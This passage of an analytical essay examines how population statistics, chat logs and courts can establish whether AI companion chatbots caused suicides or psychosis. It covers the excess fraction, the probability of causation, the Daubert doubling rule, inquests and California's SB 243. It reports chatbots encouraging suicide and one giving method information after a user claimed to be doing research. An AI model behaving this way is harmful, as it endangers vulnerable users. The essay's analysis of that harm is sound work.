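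Both can be true of one person, as they were for one of Sixth Tone's interviewees. She had built a companion modelled on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She described the chatting as an addiction that made her cling to the past, yet she felt a wave of grief when Doubao shut the companion down. Her grief is evidence that the shutdown hurt her, but it is weak evidence about whether she will be better off in a year.

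The way a companion disappears probably matters as well. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine different versions of an update. On a scale from 0 to 100, expected mourning averaged 8 if the companion stayed the same, 51 if it turned cold, and 39 if it turned cold but users could restore the old one. Participants were only predicting their reactions, and people often misjudge how they will feel. Still, the results suggest that some of the harm comes from how the company makes the change, not only from life without the companion.

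Zhao and colleagues found slightly less loneliness when people gave up AI assistants, while Replika's users wrote about despair. Differences between the two groups help explain the contrast. Zhao's participants volunteered, mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks and knew when they would get it back. Replika's users had no warning, and many regarded the companion as a partner.

To learn about the harm of use, researchers should pay more attention to people whom a ban prevents from starting. A 13-year-old who would have joined Character.AI in 2026 never forms an attachment to its characters, and so doesn't grieve their loss. Researchers can't identify these children individually, but they could compare places or schools where many teenagers used to join with those where few did. If companions harm young people, loneliness should fall more where the ban prevented more of them from starting.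 The comparison would again depend on parallel trends, and would need several years of pre-ban data to make that assumption believable.

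## How far a population estimate speaks to one person's harm

If one of these studies produced an accurate relative risk for suicide or psychosis among chatbot users, a regulator could use it to estimate how many people a restriction would protect. The family of one user who died could learn much less from it about that death.

In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) distinguish two kinds of causal question using a lawsuit over Lipitor, a cholesterol drug that more than three thousand women blamed for their diabetes. A woman deciding whether to take Lipitor wants to know the effects of a cause. She can compare how often diabetes develops in similar women who do and don't take the drug. A woman who took it and now has diabetes wants to know the cause of an effect. She knows that both events happened, but not whether one led to the other. Trials, surveys and natural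 experiments measure the effects of causes, whereas a bereaved family asking whether a chatbot led to a death wants to know the cause of an effect.

### The excess fraction

Experts usually get from one to the other with a short calculation. Suppose that 150 of every million chatbot users have a first psychotic episode in a year, and that 100 would have had one without chatbots. The relative risk is 1.5, and 50 of the 150 cases are extra. The extra cases as a share of all cases among users are the excess fraction:

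(150 − 100) ÷ 150 = 1/3

Dividing every number by the 100 expected cases gives a formula that needs only the relative risk (RR):

excess fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

| Relative risk | Cases among users for every 100 expected | Excess cases | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 300 | 75% |

If the relative risk is above 2, more than half of the cases among users are excess cases, so a case picked at random is more likely than not to be one of them. "More likely than not" is also the usual standard of proof in American civil lawsuits. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes a 1982 ruling that applied this reasoning to a nerve disease that followed swine flu vaccination.

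Some drugs pass this test easily. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) discusses benfluorex, a French diabetes drug that many people took to lose weight. A study of more than a million diabetic patients found that those who took it had 3.1 times the risk of being hospitalized with heart valve disease (95% interval 2.4 to 4.0). That implies an excess fraction of 68 percent, or 58 percent at the bottom of the interval.

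Nobody has found anything comparable for chatbots. The survey that linked daily AI use to depression implied a relative risk of about 1.2, so even if AI had caused the whole difference, which is unlikely, the excess fraction would be 17 percent. If ChatGPT added 720 suicides a year to the 72,000 expected by coincidence, as in the earlier example, the excess fraction would be 1 percent. A court that required a relative risk above 2 would reject the claims of all 72,720 families, including the 720 whose relatives died because of ChatGPT.

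### Cases that come early

In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins (1988) showed that the excess fraction can badly understate how many people an exposure harmed. In their hypothetical group of former soldiers who had been near a nuclear weapons test, 24 develop leukaemia over the next 20 years. Only 18 would have developed it without the radiation, so the excess fraction is 6 out of 24, or 25 percent.

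The radiation may have caused mutations in six men and done nothing to the rest, in which case it harmed six. Or it may have made every case of leukaemia start five years early. Without it, 18 of the 24 men would still have fallen ill within the 20 years, only later, and the other six would have fallen ill after the study ended. In that case the radiation harmed all 24. A larger study wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both produce 24 cases where 18 were expected.

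Longer follow-up can make the gap worse. Greenland and Robins point out that rabies killed practically every American born in 1860 who developed it, yet all of them would have died within 120 years anyway. The excess fraction for rabies over that period is therefore zero.

This matters for the 13-year-old girl in London, whose doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder after her manic episode. If the chatbot brought on at 13 an episode that she would otherwise have had at 16, it did her serious harm, but a study that followed girls like her to 18 would count no excess case. This problem may be smaller for suicide, because suicidal crises often pass, and someone who gets through one may never die by suicide.

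Greenland and Robins acknowledge that counting everyone whose illness came early also has a drawback, because it ignores how much earlier the illness came. A soldier shot ten seconds before a shell would have killed him counts the same as one who would have lived another 70 years. Greenland and Robins suggest estimating the years of healthy life lost, which seems a better measure for psychosis as well.

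In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), Greenland complained that experts had confused the excess fraction with the probability of causation so often that the error had entered court precedents and legislation. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, replies that such objections are speculative without evidence, and that if there is serious evidence that the risk is concentrated in some people, researchers can study those people and apply the argument from relative risk to them. That is a fair answer when researchers can identify the susceptible people in advance, but it doesn't help with the soldiers, because no subgroup study would reveal whose leukaemia had come early.

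### What the relative risk can and can't pin down

Even if we set timing aside and ask only whether someone would have escaped the outcome during the study period, the relative risk rarely gives a single answer. Some users become ill only because of the chatbot. Some stay well only because of it, and others become ill either way. So:

cases with the chatbot = people it harmed + people ill either way

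cases without the chatbot = people it protected + people ill either way

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

people it harmed = excess cases + people it protected

A perfect study would measure the number of excess cases but not how many people the chatbot protected, so the number harmed could be larger than the excess.

The probability of causation is the chance that an exposed person who suffered the outcome would have escaped it without the exposure. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out the tightest limits that data can place on it. If there is no confounding, the lower limit is the excess fraction, or zero if the relative risk is below 1. The upper limit is:

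chance of escaping the outcome without the exposure ÷ chance of suffering it with the exposure

If this comes to more than 1, the upper limit is 100 percent, as it always is for an outcome as rare as suicide. The probability of causation is therefore between 75 and 100 percent for a relative risk of 4, and between 17 and 100 percent for a relative risk of 1.2. Tian and Pearl call the courts' threshold of 2 conservative because, although a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability above one half, the probability can also exceed one half when the relative risk is lower.

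All of this assumes no confounding. In the invented depression study in the first section, the relative risk of 1.5 would put the lower limit at 33 percent, even though chatbots had no effect on anyone.

Confounding can also hide a harm. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it, so the excess fraction is only 12.5 percent. Outside the trial, where patients choose whether to take the drug, 2 of the 1,000 who take it die, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who don't, so the drug appears to prevent deaths.

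According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. In the other data set, 28 patients who never took it died. They account for all the deaths expected without the drug, so both of the users who died would have lived if they hadn't taken it. The drug had looked safe because patients who were already dying avoided it.

Tian and Pearl invented these numbers, but researchers could apply the method to chatbots if they had both a trial and ordinary usage records for the same kind of people. They are more likely to have such data for depression than for suicide. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) has since proved a general formula for exposures and outcomes with more than two levels, such as hours of use or grades of depression.

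### A product that harms some and protects others

To replace the limits with a single value, researchers must also assume monotonicity, which means that the exposure never protects anyone from the outcome. The number of people harmed then equals the number of excess cases, and the probability of causation equals the excess fraction.

Monotonicity, the assumption that an exposure never prevents the harm in anyone, is easy to accept for benfluorex, since it is hard to see how the drug would protect anyone's heart valves. It is much harder to accept for chatbots, because the same product might persuade one suicidal user to call a friend and offer to draft another's suicide note.

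| Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Would die | Survive | 40 |
| Would die | Die | 60 |
| Would survive | Die | 40 |

If a chatbot prevented 40 of 100 expected deaths and caused 40 others, 100 people would still die. The relative risk would be 1 and the excess fraction zero, even though the chatbot caused 40 of the 100 deaths. If it prevented 60 and caused 60 others, the relative risk would still be 1, but the chatbot would more likely than not have caused any given death.

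With a relative risk of 1, Tian and Pearl's limits on the probability that the chatbot caused a particular death run from 0 to 100 percent, so population data alone can't narrow the range. The upper limit is implausible, because the chatbot could have caused every death only if it had also prevented every suicide that would otherwise have happened. Evidence about prevention can therefore lower that limit. If we had good reason to think that chatbots prevent no more than 5 in 100 of the suicides that would otherwise happen, a relative risk of 1 would mean that they cause no more than 5 in 100 of those that do.

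### Do chatbots prevent suicides?

The best-known evidence that chatbots prevent suicide attempts comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them, or 3 percent, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that it had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" at least once.

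The students could be wrong about what they would have done without Replika, and Maples and colleagues had no comparison group. They also wrote in their abstract that Replika halted suicidal "ideation", or thoughts, which is different from stopping an attempt. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, and most who attempt it survive, so 30 such reports probably represent far fewer than 30 saved lives.

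The way Maples and colleagues recruited people is a bigger problem. They emailed Replika's users and gave a $20 gift card to those who completed the survey. People who had quit Replika because it made them feel worse were presumably less likely to take part, and anyone who had died could not. The survey could therefore find suicides that Replika had prevented but none that it had caused. They warn of selection bias and say that others should study the benefits further before drawing conclusions.

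The data are also from late 2021, when Replika combined a language model with scripts written by clinical psychologists. If a user typed certain words about suicide, it immediately referred them to a crisis line. Those referrals may account for some of the benefit, and a newer chatbot might do better or worse.

For these reasons, the 3 percent is useless as an estimate of how many suicides chatbots prevent. But monotonicity assumes that chatbots never prevent any. Thirty people say that a chatbot did, and it would be surprising if they were all mistaken, so their accounts are enough to make the assumption doubtful.

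### Facts about the person

An average relative risk may not match any one person's risk. If chatbots were dangerous only for people with a history of psychosis, for example, the average would understate the risk for them and overstate it for everyone else.

| Group | Episodes expected without chatbots | Episodes with chatbots | Relative risk | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of psychosis | 10 | 40 | 4 | 75% |
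| No such history | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0% |
| Everyone | 60 | 90 | 1.5 | 33% |

The figure of 33 percent is wrong for both groups. For a user with a history of psychosis who had an episode, the probability that the chatbot caused it is at least 75 percent. For a user without that history, the same study does not support any minimum. Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* how to use such facts about the people studied to narrow the limits on this probability.

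Studying a narrower group makes the comparison with one person more relevant but the estimate less precise, because the group has fewer people in it. Someone may be 19, recently bereaved, sleeping badly and related to a person with bipolar disorder, and no study will include enough people like that to estimate their risk precisely.

Dawid, Musio and Fienberg set out three conditions for applying group data to one person. The study must compare users and non-users who are otherwise alike, among people who share the person's known characteristics. The person must also resemble those participants. And the assessor must know enough about the person that their choice to use the product gives no further information about their risk. This last condition is especially hard to meet for chatbots. Someone who confides in one at three in the morning may be in a much worse state than their medical records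 suggest, and may therefore have been at higher risk even without it.

Other risk factors do not simply subtract from the probability that the chatbot caused the harm. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of a smoker with lung cancer who has lived for years beside a busy road. Smoking and air pollution may both have caused the cancer, in the sense that he would have avoided it if either had been absent. The probabilities of causation for different causes can therefore add up to more than 100 percent.

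The British man who became manic after taking several drugs might have stayed well if he had skipped either the drugs or the long conversations with ChatGPT. If so, both caused his mania. Strong evidence that the drugs played a part weakens the case against ChatGPT only if the drugs would have been enough on their own. Likewise, Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts help OpenAI's case only to the extent that they would have led to his death without ChatGPT.

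### How a chat log moves the estimate

In the invented example with 100 deaths, the chatbot caused 40, so the starting probability that it caused any one death is 40 percent. Suppose the chatbot encouraged suicide in the logs of 30 of those 40 people, but in the logs of 6 of the other 60.

| | Chatbot caused the death | Chatbot did not | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log contains encouragement | 30 | 6 | 83% |
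| Log contains none | 10 | 54 | 16% |

Finding encouragement in the log raises the probability that the chatbot caused the death from 40 to 83 percent, and finding none lowers it to 16 percent, while the relative risk stays at 1. In practice nobody can count the 30 logs with encouragement among the deaths the chatbot caused or the 6 among the others. A judge or psychiatrist has to estimate how much more common encouragement would be in the first group, and two careful people could reach quite different estimates.

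Chat logs are often better at ruling out a cause than at proving one. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, studied what the steps between a cause and its effect can tell us about whether the cause was responsible. In their example, a medicine raises children's chance of good health from one third to two thirds. For a healthy child who was given it, the probability that the medicine was responsible lies between 50 and 100 percent. No matter how many similar intermediate steps investigators confirmed, the lower limit might rise only to 58 percent. Finding that a step did not happen can be much more informative, and sometimes reduces the probability to zero. If a family says that a chatbot talked their son out of taking his medication, and the complete log never mentions medication, investigators can rule out that explanation.

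Long explanations are also weaker than they look. An exposure causes an outcome through a chain of steps only if each step causes the next. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a chatbot's advice made a patient distrust his medication, 80 percent sure that this distrust made him stop taking it, and 70 percent sure that stopping caused his relapse. If the steps are independent and the chatbot had no other way of causing the relapse, the probability that it did so is:

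0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50

Each step looks likely, but the whole chain is no better than a coin toss.

### Null averages and proven cases

A chatbot can harm one person even if its average effect across a population is zero. For example, the finding that frequent AI users did not become more depressed would not refute a case in which one patient's chat log and medical history pointed strongly to harm. But a null result makes it less likely that chatbots harm large numbers of people, unless they also help similar numbers, so it should lower an assessor's starting estimate of the probability of harm before they read the log.

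A proven case of harm does not show that a product does more harm than good. Suppose 100 suicides are expected in a year, and a chatbot prevents 40 of them but causes 20 others. Eighty people die instead of 100, so withdrawing the chatbot would result in 20 more deaths a year. Yet the chatbot caused a quarter of the deaths that did occur, and the families of those 20 people would all have a legitimate grievance.

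In both situations, it would help to compare the chatbot with a safer version of itself. In the example where the relative risk was 1, the chatbot prevented 40 deaths and caused 40. A version that prevented the same 40 and caused none would leave 60 deaths instead of 100. Compared with that version, the original has a relative risk of 1.67 and an excess fraction of 40 percent, which is the share of deaths it caused. A staged release to random groups of users could provide this comparison. If the new safeguards also drove away some people whom the original would have saved, the excess fraction would again be only a minimum estimate of that share.

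## How courts use each kind of evidence

Courts can't wait for researchers to narrow down the probability of causation. A judge or jury has to decide whether a company must pay, usually all or nothing, based on the evidence available at trial. American courts developed most of their rules for this in disputes over drugs and chemicals, which do their damage invisibly inside the body. Those rules don't fit chatbots well, because there is detailed evidence of the exposure in chat logs but so far little evidence of the harm from population studies.

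### Proof in two steps

In an American toxic injury case, the plaintiff must prove both general and specific causation, and the court does not consider specific causation unless the plaintiff has proved general causation. Expert witnesses usually testify on both. For general causation, they draw on population studies, animal experiments and knowledge of how the body works. For specific causation, a doctor typically lists the possible causes of the plaintiff's illness and tries to rule out everything except the product.

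Judges also decide whether the jury will hear an expert. In the leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two boys with serious limb defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 population studies of about 130,000 patients and found none that showed Bendectin causing birth defects. The boys' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, on the drug's chemical similarity to substances that do cause birth defects, and on new analyses of the existing population studies.

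In the Bendectin case, the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's methods are reliable and that the testimony fits the question in dispute. It didn't decide who was right about the drug. Judges can ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method goes wrong and how widely scientists accept it. California's courts, which are hearing the coordinated cases against OpenAI, use a similar test of their own.

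The requirement of fit could keep out much of the research on chatbots. Zhao and colleagues' finding about loneliness, for example, doesn't fit a claim about suicide or psychosis.

Some chatbot cases may not need the first step, though. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter after she pressed her boyfriend, by text and phone, to go through with his suicide. The conviction rested on what the two had said to each other, and nobody had to produce a relative risk for such messages. A family with a log of a chatbot encouraging suicide could argue similarly, since jurors already know that words can influence people. The argument is much weaker for psychosis, because few jurors know from experience what brings on a psychotic episode.

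### When the risk has to double

A federal appeals court applied the arithmetic that links a relative risk of 2 to a probability of one half when *Daubert* returned to it in 1995. Limb defects also occur without Bendectin, so the boys' experts had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. None of them said it did, and the boys lost. The court admitted that this standard would deny compensation to some people whom a drug had injured. It also said that a smaller relative risk might be enough when combined with other evidence about the plaintiff.

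Texas is stricter. In a 2011 case about a man who had a fatal heart attack after taking the painkiller Vioxx, its supreme court required plaintiffs who rely on population studies to produce at least two showing a statistically significant doubling of the risk. The court treated this as a requirement for general causation. That seems a mistake, because a relative risk of 1.5, if real, already shows that the product can cause the injury.

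New Jersey's supreme court declined to make a relative risk of 2 the threshold for proving causation in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), which concerned a man who died of colon cancer after working with asbestos. It treated that figure as one piece of evidence among others, and accepted that an expert might start from a lower relative risk and then rule out other causes.

Ruling out other causes can make a real difference. Suppose that 100 people would fall ill without a product and 150 do with it, so the excess fraction is 33 percent. An expert shows that the plaintiff has none of the risk factors behind 60 of the 100 expected cases. That leaves 40 expected cases to set against the 50 excess ones:

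50 ÷ (40 + 50) ≈ 56%

But this assumes that all the excess cases occurred in people without those risk factors. If chatbots mainly harm people who were already ill, as many of the published cases suggest, evidence that the plaintiff had been healthy would make the chatbot less likely to be responsible.

New Jersey's approach makes more sense for chatbots. A chat log can greatly raise or lower the probability that the chatbot caused the harm, and a strict threshold could keep a jury from seeing the log.

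### The Blue Bus

Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether statistics alone can ever be enough to prove a case. Serjeants' Inn's *Inquest Law Update* (2024), a set of training slides from a London barristers' chambers, uses the standard example. A bus kills a pedestrian, and the only eyewitness is colour-blind. The Blue Bus company runs three quarters of the buses on that street, and the Red Bus company runs the rest. The bus probably belonged to the Blue Bus company, yet most people feel that a court shouldn't hold the company responsible. Many feel the same even if it runs 99 percent of the buses.

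Bridget Dolan, the barrister who wrote this part of the slides, argues that the percentages are equally compatible with a story in which the bus was red. She then adds tyre marks near the victim that match every blue bus but only 2 percent of red ones. If three quarters of the buses are blue, the marks raise the probability that a blue bus was responsible to:

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.02) ≈ 99.3%

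A verdict against the Blue Bus company seems reasonable when tyre marks point to one of its buses, although the probability that its bus was involved is hardly higher than when the only evidence was that the company ran 99 percent of the buses. Both kinds of evidence are statistical, but the tyre marks come from this accident.

One reply is that this intuition makes courts less accurate. Over 100 such accidents, a court that always found against the Blue Bus company would be wrong about 25 times, compared with about 75 times for a court that never did. We would probably accept an eyewitness who was right three times out of four, so on this view we should also accept a traffic count that is right equally often.

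I think the best answer concerns incentives.

If courts decided every case by traffic share, the Blue Bus company would pay for every unexplained accident however carefully its drivers drove, and the Red Bus company could be careless without paying for any of them.

That answer is less persuasive against a relative risk, because an AI company could lower its product's relative risk by making the product safer, while the Blue Bus company can't shrink its share of the traffic by driving carefully. But the relative risk is the same for a user whose chatbot urged him to call his family as for one whose chatbot drafted a suicide note, so a court that relied on it alone would have to treat their families alike.

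English courts have refused to rely on statistics alone, even where the link is far stronger than any found between chatbots and mental-health harm. Dolan describes an inquest in which the coroner concluded that asbestos exposure in a woman's flat had caused her death from mesothelioma, a cancer strongly linked to asbestos. The flat had contained asbestos panels until 2003, but there was no evidence that she had ever breathed in dust from them. In 2021 the High Court held that the coroner had been wrong to assume that she had.

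A low suicide rate among people with a condition doesn't show what would have saved a particular patient. In a Welsh case on Dolan's slides, an expert said that over 99 percent of people with a certain condition do not go on to kill themselves, and called the patient's death preventable. An expert would make the same mistake by arguing that Adam Raine would have lived without ChatGPT because very few 16-year-olds die by suicide.

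Population figures can still support other evidence. *Coronial Causation* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2019) describes a 2019 case about a Mr Bibby, who had a cardiac arrest and waited too long for an ambulance. The court said that coroners must consider all relevant evidence, which can include survival rates in a particular group (Adams, *Administrative Court considers the use in an inquest of statistical evidence*, 2019). The expert had also considered Bibby's condition when the police arrived and his lack of any underlying disease.

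### Claims that don't need proof for each victim

British Columbia's Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act (2000) lets the province sue tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers as a group, without naming individual patients or proving why any of them fell ill. The province must prove that a company breached a duty, that smoking can cause the disease, and that the company's type of product was on sale in the province at the time. The court must then presume that the breach caused some of the disease in the population, unless the company proves otherwise. The court calculates the total cost from population data and divides it among the companies according to market share.

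The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law in 2005. Twenty years later, an Ontario court approved a C$32.5 billion settlement between three tobacco companies and the provinces, territories and smokers suing them.

Suppose that 120,000 chatbot users in a province became depressed in a year, that 100,000 of them would have done so anyway, and that treatment costs $3,000 per person. The relative risk is 1.2, so under a strict doubling rule all 120,000 would lose their individual lawsuits. Under a law like British Columbia's, the province could recover the cost of the excess cases:

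20,000 × $3,000 = $60 million

It would still need a sound estimate of the relative risk, and confounding would be just as much of a problem. In 2024 British Columbia introduced a bill that would have extended this approach to other products, and social media was one of the intended targets. The province paused the bill weeks later, after several platforms agreed to work with it on online safety.

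Market-share liability addresses a different problem, which is identifying the company that made the product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court considered claims by women who blamed their tumours on DES, a drug their mothers had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and the women couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. Families suing over chatbots rarely need this rule, because the account shows which product the person used.

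Courts could also make a company pay each victim in proportion to the probability that it caused the injury. In this invented example, every case is worth $1 million in damages, and the probability of causation equals the excess fraction.

| Relative risk | Cases among users | Excess cases | Total paid if risk must double | Total paid in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 120 | 20 | $0 | $20 million |
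| 3 | 300 | 200 | $300 million | $200 million |

Proportional payment makes the company's total bill match the harm it caused. But the people its product injured get too little, and the other claimants get money for an illness they would have had anyway.

British nuclear employers and trade unions have run a similar scheme for workers with cancer since 1982. It pays part of the compensation once the probability that radiation caused the cancer reaches 20 percent, and all of it at 50 percent or more. Judges have been more cautious. An English exception for mesothelioma, which Dolan also describes, lets a worker who can't show whose asbestos caused the cancer succeed by showing that an employer materially increased the risk. In 2006 the country's highest court limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months.

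American states can sue companies under consumer-protection laws, which punish deceptive or unfair conduct, so they don't have to prove that the conduct made any particular person ill. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in such a case. The state had accused Meta of misleading users about the safety of its platforms and enabling child sexual exploitation on them (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*).

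Governments can also allege a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public has a right to, such as public health. Such claims against opioid manufacturers have had mixed success. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, partly because it thought nuisance law was never meant to cover the sale of a lawful product.

Of these routes, consumer protection has got furthest against chatbot companies. Kentucky sued Character Technologies under its consumer-protection law in January 2026. That June, several states subpoenaed OpenAI for information in an investigation of user safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Market-share and proportional liability seem to be untested against chatbot companies. Private plaintiffs are still bringing individual claims.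 In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three negligence suits against OpenAI, in which it represents the plaintiffs.

### The Los Angeles verdict

No jury has decided whether a chatbot caused a user's death, but one has decided a similar question about social media. On 25 March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Her lawyers argued that the companies had deliberately made their platforms addictive and knew they harmed young people. The companies replied that their services could not be blamed for complex mental health problems.

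Kaley also testified about her early life. She said that social media had made her mental health struggles worse (Fortune, 2026), so her case didn't depend on showing that social media was the only cause.

The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube required the jury to decide whether the company's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." and whether its failure to warn was also a substantial factor. The jury answered yes to both questions. The form had no separate question about general causation, and jurors didn't have to estimate a relative risk or a probability.

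California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause. Under an optional last sentence, conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

Jurors saw internal Meta documents and heard from Kaley. The verdict form doesn't include their reasons, so it is unclear how much weight they gave to population studies. The verdict is therefore poor evidence about whether social media harms teenagers in general. MLex reports that, according to the plaintiff's lawyers, the jurors deliberated for nine days and split 10 to 2. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent of each.

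In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies a new trial. They had argued that the claims were barred by Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. According to Sunil, she answered that the law doesn't cover the companies' own design choices and that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content. An AI company would find it harder to blame other people's content, since its own product writes the replies.

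Meta and YouTube appealed the jury verdict in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). A second trial, with plaintiffs aged 16 and 18, did not get past jury selection. Meta settled with the older plaintiff on 30 October (MyNewsLA, *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026), and Snap settled with both the following Monday (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

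In June more than 3,300 similar suits were pending in California's state courts and about 2,400 in a federal court. Kaley's trial was a test case, or bellwether, which helps both sides estimate what the other claims are worth. But the other plaintiffs have different histories, so a jury's view of what harmed Kaley can't establish what harmed them.

### Inquests

In England and Wales, a coroner investigates unexplained and unnatural deaths at an inquest, which can't decide whether anyone is legally liable. According to the Chief Coroner's *Conclusions*, official guidance for coroners, inquests use the same standard of proof as civil courts, the balance of probabilities. But the amount of causation required is low. The coroner need only find that something probably contributed to the death more than minimally, negligibly or trivially.

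A coroner who is fairly sure that a chatbot made a small but real contribution to a death can therefore say so, but one who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it was the main cause generally can't record it as a cause. Dolan points out that making the death more likely isn't enough, so a relative risk wouldn't settle the matter here either. The threshold is close to California's "more than remote or trivial". The bigger difference is that a coroner's finding doesn't make anyone pay.

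The best-known inquest finding about online harm concerns Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in November 2017. In 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, found that algorithms had supplied her with material about self-harm and suicide, some of which she had not requested. She already had a depressive illness. Walker concluded that the material had probably worsened her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", according to The Independent's *Molly Russell inquest* (2022). He didn't have to decide whether she would have lived without the material, and he mentioned no population studies in his concluding remarks.

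A later ruling makes it easier to examine harm that works through a person's state of mind. Jodey Whiting died by suicide after the British government stopped her benefits. The High Court thought an expert had linked this decision only to her mental state and not to her death. According to Serjeants' Inn, the Court of Appeal rejected that distinction in 2023 because her mental health problems had led to her suicide. By the same reasoning, a coroner could consider whether months of conversation with a chatbot had made someone more ill.

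At least two inquests have heard evidence about ChatGPT. One concerned a 23-year-old woman in Bolton whose last recorded messages were requests to ChatGPT for help, according to Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*. The pathologist couldn't determine how she had died, and the coroner recorded an open conclusion. Her turning to ChatGPT last isn't evidence that it harmed her, especially since police found she had no other contacts.

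The inquest into the death of Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire who died in May 2025, heard that he had asked ChatGPT about methods of suicide hours before his death, according to The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT suggested that he contact a helpline but answered after he said he was asking for research. The inquest also heard that a "bully or be bullied" culture at his former school had helped shape his struggles. Under the inquest threshold, the school and the chatbot could both have contributed. The log is better evidence that a safeguard failed than that the answer contributed to his death. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, said he was concerned about the effect of AI software but felt unable to act because its scope was growing so fast.

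## How individual cases have shaped laws and incident registers

Lawmakers can restrict a product because it might be dangerous, without first deciding what caused a particular death. They can also give each kind of evidence whatever weight they like. California has passed two laws on companion chatbots, and the deaths of two teenagers dominated the debate over both.

### How SB 243 became law

Senator Steve Padilla's bill, SB 243, came before the California Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025. The committee's staff briefing, *Companion chatbots* (2025), described two teenagers at length, Sewell Setzer and J.F. It quoted from Setzer's conversations with his chatbot. J.F. was an autistic 17-year-old in Texas who had begun to harm himself, lost 20 pounds and withdrawn from his family while using Character.AI.

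The briefing contained little population evidence, and neither of the two sources it quoted measured anyone's health. One was an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs, which found that sexual role-play was the second most popular use. The other was a report in which OpenAI said that some testers seemed to be forming a bond with its model.

In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) added more cases, including that of a Belgian father of two who died by suicide after long conversations about the climate with a chatbot called Eliza. It also added a few more statistics. It cited research in which about 12 percent of users had turned to companion chatbots because they were lonely. It also cited what it called a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, apparently the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the few who used ChatGPT as a companion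 were lonelier and socialised less. The same pattern would appear if lonely people were more likely to turn to ChatGPT for company.

Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, testified at several hearings. She travelled from Florida to tell the Assembly committee about her son's "prolonged engagement with manipulative and deceptive chatbots", according to *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243*.

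Trade groups argued that the bill shouldn't cover general-purpose chatbots, which they considered much less likely to deceive anyone. The committee's staff responded by citing cases of people who had become intensely attached to ChatGPT. In August, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. The next day Padilla sent every legislator a letter, published by the California Senate (2025), arguing that Adam's death made it necessary to keep products like ChatGPT in the bill. The final definition is broad enough to include them.

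The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3, according to Senator Steve Padilla's press release *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. In the same release, Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at Berkeley, made the most explicit population argument for the bill. She said that social media addiction had significantly raised the risk of suicide among minors, and that companion chatbots seemed at least as addictive. Both claims are open to doubt. The Facebook study found worse mental health among college students but did not measure suicide among minors, and in the one trial that compared Replika with word games, the games were more habit-forming.

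### What companies must do and report

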